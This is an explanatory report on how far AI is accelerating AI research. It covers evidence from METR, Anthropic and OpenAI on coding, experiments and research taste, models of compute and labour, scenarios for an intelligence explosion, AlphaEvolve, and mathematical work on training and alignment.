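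Measuring how much AI helps developers by experiment has become hard. In early 2025, a randomized trial by METR found that AI tools made experienced developers 19% slower. When METR (2026) tried to repeat the trial, many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who gain most from AI probably refused most often, which would make AI look less useful than it is. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and could not reliably time people who ran several agents at once. It concluded that the new data were unreliable, but that AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than it had a year before.

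Anthropic expects code review to become the next bottleneck if people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. The company has responded by having another copy of Claude read every proposed change. It ran this reviewer on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website.

### Optimizing systems and running experiments

AI is also very good at optimization when it can time each attempt. For every new model, Anthropic runs a test in which Claude must speed up a program that trains a small AI model, without breaking it. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview could make it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. That comparison covers only a day's human work, and nobody knows how much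 faster a person could make the program in a month.

Larger systems are harder for AI agents. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) summarizes a second set of OpenAI figures, published in November, in which the company's agents failed at 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, which means running a trained model to answer users' requests. METR found that public optimization contests had not clearly sped up by August. A 52-fold speed-up on a small program is therefore weak evidence of how much faster a company can train its largest model.

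Agents now do much of the routine work of running experiments. They succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved checking on training runs, according to Udinmwen. At OpenAI, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, though the company had also acquired far more computing power. Attendance fell at the office hours that several OpenAI teams held for colleagues with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them.

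Anthropic reports that a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of its training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers but little information. Claude changed one setting at a time until it found that an obscure debugging option caused the crashes. It then reproduced the fault and confirmed that a repair worked. This took about two hours, while a person would normally have needed two or three days. Claude could tell whether it had succeeded by checking whether the jobs still crashed.

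### Choosing ideas and interpreting results

People still make most of the important choices. At OpenAI, high-level planning made up a minimal share of the text that coding agents produced in August. A plan is much shorter than a program, so this share may understate the agents' role in planning. But OpenAI also says that people set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

Anthropic has tried to measure judgment directly. It went through records of researchers working with Claude and found 129 moments when the researcher had chosen a wrong direction and later corrected it. It showed models the work up to each of those moments and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better. It preferred the suggestions of Anthropic's best model of November 2025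 51% of the time, and those of its best model of April 2026 64% of the time.

Anthropic picked these moments because the person had chosen badly, so 64% does not mean that Claude usually has better judgment than its researchers. With 129 cases, each percentage has a margin of error of 8 or 9 points. The improvement is probably real, but it could be much smaller or larger than 13 points. The test also covers interpretation, since a researcher has to understand the last result to choose the next step. However, it includes only steps within an investigation that somebody has already decided to start.

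In another project, agents ran a whole investigation. They had to find out how well a weaker AI model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The score was

share of gap recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

where the floor is how well the weak model does alone and the ceiling is how well the strong model does when it trains on correct answers. If the floor were 60 and the ceiling 80, a result of 70 would score 50%. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97%, after a total of 800 hours and about $18,000 of computing. They proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with each other.

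This is the best case so far of AI doing research from start to finish, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring method. The agents' solution also didn't transfer cleanly to the large models that Anthropic sells. AI did badly in the tests by METR and by Kapoor and colleagues, which lacked such a clear score.

### OpenAI's automated researcher

In autumn 2025 OpenAI set out to build an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. On 6 September 2026 it said it had met the first goal. It defines an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

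The words "under human direction" are important, because OpenAI's agents still often needed help. The company reported that over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. In November, agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help. An AI intern that needs this much supervision could still be very useful, especially since it can work all night and run in many copies. But OpenAI's second goal requires a system that does much more on its own, and as of December the company has about 15 months to build one.

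### How much faster is the whole process?

In the most thorough outside study, METR staff spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that, on an index combining many benchmarks, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

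The figure is sensitive to the method. Other reasonable choices give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate falls to 1.4 if METR includes models from other companies. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. If AI is improving more slowly at other work, the index would not show it.

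METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop AI research from speeding up further over the next year. Outsiders can't fully check this reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low. But it thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

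The result surprised many well-informed people. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Mowshowitz had not expected the result to surprise anyone.

### Computing power and the cause of the speed-up

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks METR gives AI too much credit. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, but Tadepalli is writing about the compute a company uses to test ideas. If AI lets researchers produce more ideas, the company has a good reason to buy more chips to test them, and some of the extra progress then comes from the chips.

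Tadepalli uses a formula from Greenblatt:

pace of software progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

where L is research labour, from people and AI together, and C is computing power for research. If labour and computing power both double, the pace doubles, and labour is responsible for 55% of the increase (on a logarithmic scale). Applying this share to METR's 80% would leave AI with 44%, and Tadepalli also puts AI's share below half.

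The two estimates partly measure different things. If Anthropic bought the chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI also indirectly caused the part of the speed-up that came from the chips. But the distinction between labour and chips matters for forecasts, because a company can copy an AI researcher in seconds, while adding chips takes factories, electricity and money. The formula implies that a company with no extra chips needs about 3.5 times as much labour to double the pace and 66 times as much to make it ten times as fast.

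This is more optimistic than Amdahl's law, because the formula has no ceiling if enough labour can make up for any shortage of chips. But there is a ceiling if some large experiments are essential. Nobody has good data on which is closer to the truth, since labour and computing power have grown together.

An unplanned change at OpenAI gives some evidence that chips are scarce. On 7 August the company restricted work on its Astra model because of signs that the model might have dangerous hacking abilities. Over the next week, the computing power used for experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59%. Researchers quickly increased their work on other models, which made up for about 85% of the fall. If OpenAI had had more chips than good uses for them, many of the freed chips would probably have stayed idle. OpenAI says computing power may become a more important limit as other bottlenecks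 disappear.

### How much does research taste matter?

Scarce chips make research taste more valuable. Suppose a laboratory has enough chips for 100 serious experiments a year and 5% of its ideas work, so it finds five improvements a year. If it already uses all its chips, faster programmers won't change that number, but a researcher whose ideas work 10% of the time would double it.

Anthropic plays down the importance of taste. It argues that ideas as important as the transformer come years apart, and that researchers mostly spend the time between them making something bigger, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. Claude is good at this kind of work. Anthropic adds that even if Claude never develops good taste, people could leave nearly everything else to it and each direct far more research than before.

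The weakness of this argument is that routine research also involves many small choices about what to try, and each wrong choice wastes computing time. Greenblatt agrees that much current progress comes from fairly unoriginal work, but in April he still thought AI was several years from matching the best researchers' taste. Anthropic replies, in effect, that taste may be another ability that AI lacks at first and later acquires, as happened with explaining jokes.

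Steady progress of this kind would be easy to overlook. One researcher asked 12 OpenAI models, released over about three years, to reproduce an experiment from a 2018 paper. In the experiment, two AI systems debate what an image shows in front of a judge that sees only six pixels. Almost every attempt failed until GPT-5, so anyone who looked only at success would have seen no progress for years. But the researcher had also listed 14 things that a correct program must do, and the models had met more and more of them since GPT-3.5. The task is mostly programming, so we can't be sure that taste is improving in the same way, but a series of useless research ideas doesn't show that it isn't.

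### What the CSET workshop expected

Toner and colleagues describe four ways in which automated AI research might develop:

| Expectation | What happens to progress | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | Each improvement helps AI find the next one sooner, and bottlenecks don't last | Less and less, until AI does everything |
| Fizzle | AI does more of the research, but improvements get harder to find and progress levels off | Less and less |
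| Amdahl's law | Some work resists automation and sets the pace | Stay closely involved |
| Expanding pie | Progress may be very fast, but keeps requiring new kinds of work that AI can't yet do | Remain central |

Whether AI progress explodes or fizzles out can depend on how long each doubling of AI's abilities takes compared with the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes 0.8 times as long as the last. Ten doublings would then take about four and a half years, and in theory any number of doublings would fit into five. If each doubling instead takes 1.2 times as long as the last, ten would take 26 years. Forethought, a research organization, argued in 2025 that an explosion might happen without new chips, because AI could find better training methods and model designs for existing chips.

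The workshop's participants doubted that evidence could settle in advance whether there will be an explosion or a plateau. People who expect an explosion can treat any bottleneck as a temporary problem that better tools will solve, while those who expect a plateau can say of any success that AI has automated only the easy tasks. For example, METR did not find a bottleneck, which is what we would expect before an explosion, but also if a bottleneck had not yet begun to slow progress.

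The evidence since then rules out the slowest versions of these views, in which AI stays a minor convenience for programmers, but fits the other possibilities about equally well. AI has spread from coding to debugging and running experiments, the lower rungs of a ladder of research tasks that Toner and colleagues propose. There is much less evidence about the upper rungs, proposing ideas and setting a research programme's direction. Toner and colleagues warn that such evidence may not appear until shortly before full automation.

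### AlphaEvolve: from a mathematical search to faster training

Mathematics has already helped AI research, mostly by providing methods. The clearest example is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025), which builds on FunSearch, a 2023 system that searched for programs to solve mathematical problems. FunSearch's best-known result was a new record for the cap set problem, which is to find the largest number of points one can choose in a certain kind of grid with no three in a line.

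AlphaEvolve works like this:

1. A person supplies a program, marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change, and writes an automatic test that gives any version a score.
2. AlphaEvolve picks an earlier version from its database, along with a few others for inspiration, and puts them into a prompt.
3. A language model proposes changes to the code. A fast model supplies many suggestions, and a slower, stronger model supplies fewer but better ones.
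4. AlphaEvolve runs the new version. It starts with easy tests, so that it wastes little time on bad ideas.
5. It stores promising versions in the database, which keeps some variety as well as the highest scores, and starts again.

The language model itself doesn't learn anything from this, unlike in reinforcement learning. The improvement builds up in the programs.

One task was to find ways to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices using few multiplications. Applying Strassen's method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve improved a program that searches for such methods, and the program found one that takes 48 and works for complex numbers, where nobody had beaten 49 in the 56 years since Strassen's method. Applied recursively five times to 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, the new method needs about 10% fewer multiplications than Strassen's, since (48/49)⁵ ≈ 0.90.

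Training Google's models consists largely of multiplying such tables, but AlphaEvolve sped it up through a separate task, not through this discovery. Chips multiply large tables in small blocks that fit into their fastest memory, and the best block size depends on the shape of the tables. AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule for choosing the size, scoring each rule by the running time on real chips. The new rule made the operation 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. By Amdahl's law, the operation had taken up only about 5% of the training time.

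AlphaEvolve also found a better rule for assigning jobs to Google's computers, which recovered 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing power. AlphaEvolve sped up one version of FlashAttention, a program for a central step in language models, by about 32%. A 1% gain is worth a lot of money when a training run is very expensive, but it won't cause an intelligence explosion unless there are many more such gains to find.

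In September 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI released ShinkaEvolve, which builds on the idea and needs far fewer attempts. It set a record for packing circles into a square after trying only about 150 programs. It also found a new way to spread work evenly between the parts of a mixture-of-experts model, a common design in which only some parts of a network handle each word. By April 2026 Claude, working as an ordinary coding agent, could rewrite, run and time code in Anthropic's speed test.

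Some training methods also came from work on mathematics. DeepSeek first described group relative policy optimization in a paper on mathematical reasoning, and later used it to train its general reasoning model R1. This kind of help doesn't require a new theorem, and it is distinct from transfer.

### Theorems about learning

Theorems have occasionally improved training too. Developers must choose some settings before training a model, such as the learning rate, which controls how much the weights change at each step. The best settings for a small model are usually wrong for a large one, and testing many settings on a large model is too expensive. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) used a mathematical analysis of extremely wide networks to work out how the settings should change with size.

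Each unit in a network adds up signals from the n units in the layer before. Adam, a common training method, changes every weight by roughly the same amount, and the effects of these changes tend to add up rather than cancel. Doubling n therefore roughly doubles how much one training step changes the sum. To keep that change the same, the learning rate for these weights should be proportional to 1/n. If 0.01 works best for a layer with 256 inputs, a layer with 4,096 inputs needs 0.01/16, or about 0.0006.

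Yang and colleagues tuned the training settings on a model with 40 million parameters and transferred them to one with 6.7 billion. The large model outperformed the published GPT-3 model of the same size, and the tuning took 7% as much compute as the training. In a more recent example, Amsel and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Polar Express* which sequence of simple formulas best approximates one step of Muon, a newer training method. In tests on a small language model, their version of Muon improved the model's predictions.

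Adam shows how little theorems can matter. In 2014, its inventors published a proof that it would settle on a good answer for a certain class of problems. Four years later, Reddi, Kale and Kumar found a mistake in the proof and a simple problem on which Adam fails. They proposed a corrected version of Adam with a valid proof, but most developers kept using the original because it worked well in practice.

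People proved all of these results. There is little public evidence that theorems proved by the AI systems of 2026 have improved the training of a large model, although companies might keep such a theorem secret. Theorems about learning are hard to apply because they need simplifying assumptions, such as extremely wide networks or well-behaved data, most of which don't hold in real training. AI can prove more theorems of this kind, but developers would still have to test each one on real models, which takes computing power. For a company that can measure directly whether a change helps, a proof is mostly a source of ideas to try.

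### Alignment theory

Proofs could matter more in alignment because, as with other software, tests can't cover every situation an AI system will meet. Some researchers therefore look for mathematical guarantees, or at least explanations of a network's behaviour that a computer can check.

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit where Hilton has worked, turned part of this problem into an exact conjecture, set out in *A computational no-coincidence principle* (Neyman, 2025). It concerns reversible circuits, which are simple programs that give each string of 3n zeros and ones a unique output string of the same length. In a random circuit, many of the inputs that end in n zeros should give outputs that also end in n zeros. With n = 10, about a million inputs end in 10 zeros, and each has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving an output that does too. We would therefore expect about 1,000 cases,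 and the chance of none is roughly 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵.

If a circuit has no such cases, something about its structure is surely responsible. The conjecture is that such a circuit always has a reasonably short explanation that a fast program could check, and that for at least 99% of random circuits, the program would reject any supposed explanation. A neural network that never does something dangerous might similarly have a structure that explains why, even if nobody could prove it in the usual sense.

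A precise conjecture like this suits AI mathematics very well. But a proof might show only that short explanations exist, without giving a practical way to find them. Real networks also differ a great deal from random circuits. And "dangerous" is much harder to define than "ends in n zeros", so a theorem could use the wrong definition and give people false confidence.

The best-documented help that AI has given to alignment research so far is experimental. The agents that studied how a weak model can supervise a strong one had a measurable score to improve, and they proved no theorems. Measurable scores also help companies make their models more capable, and good scores are usually easier to find for capabilities than for alignment. OpenAI hopes that an automated researcher will work on alignment too, but it warns that we "cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace".
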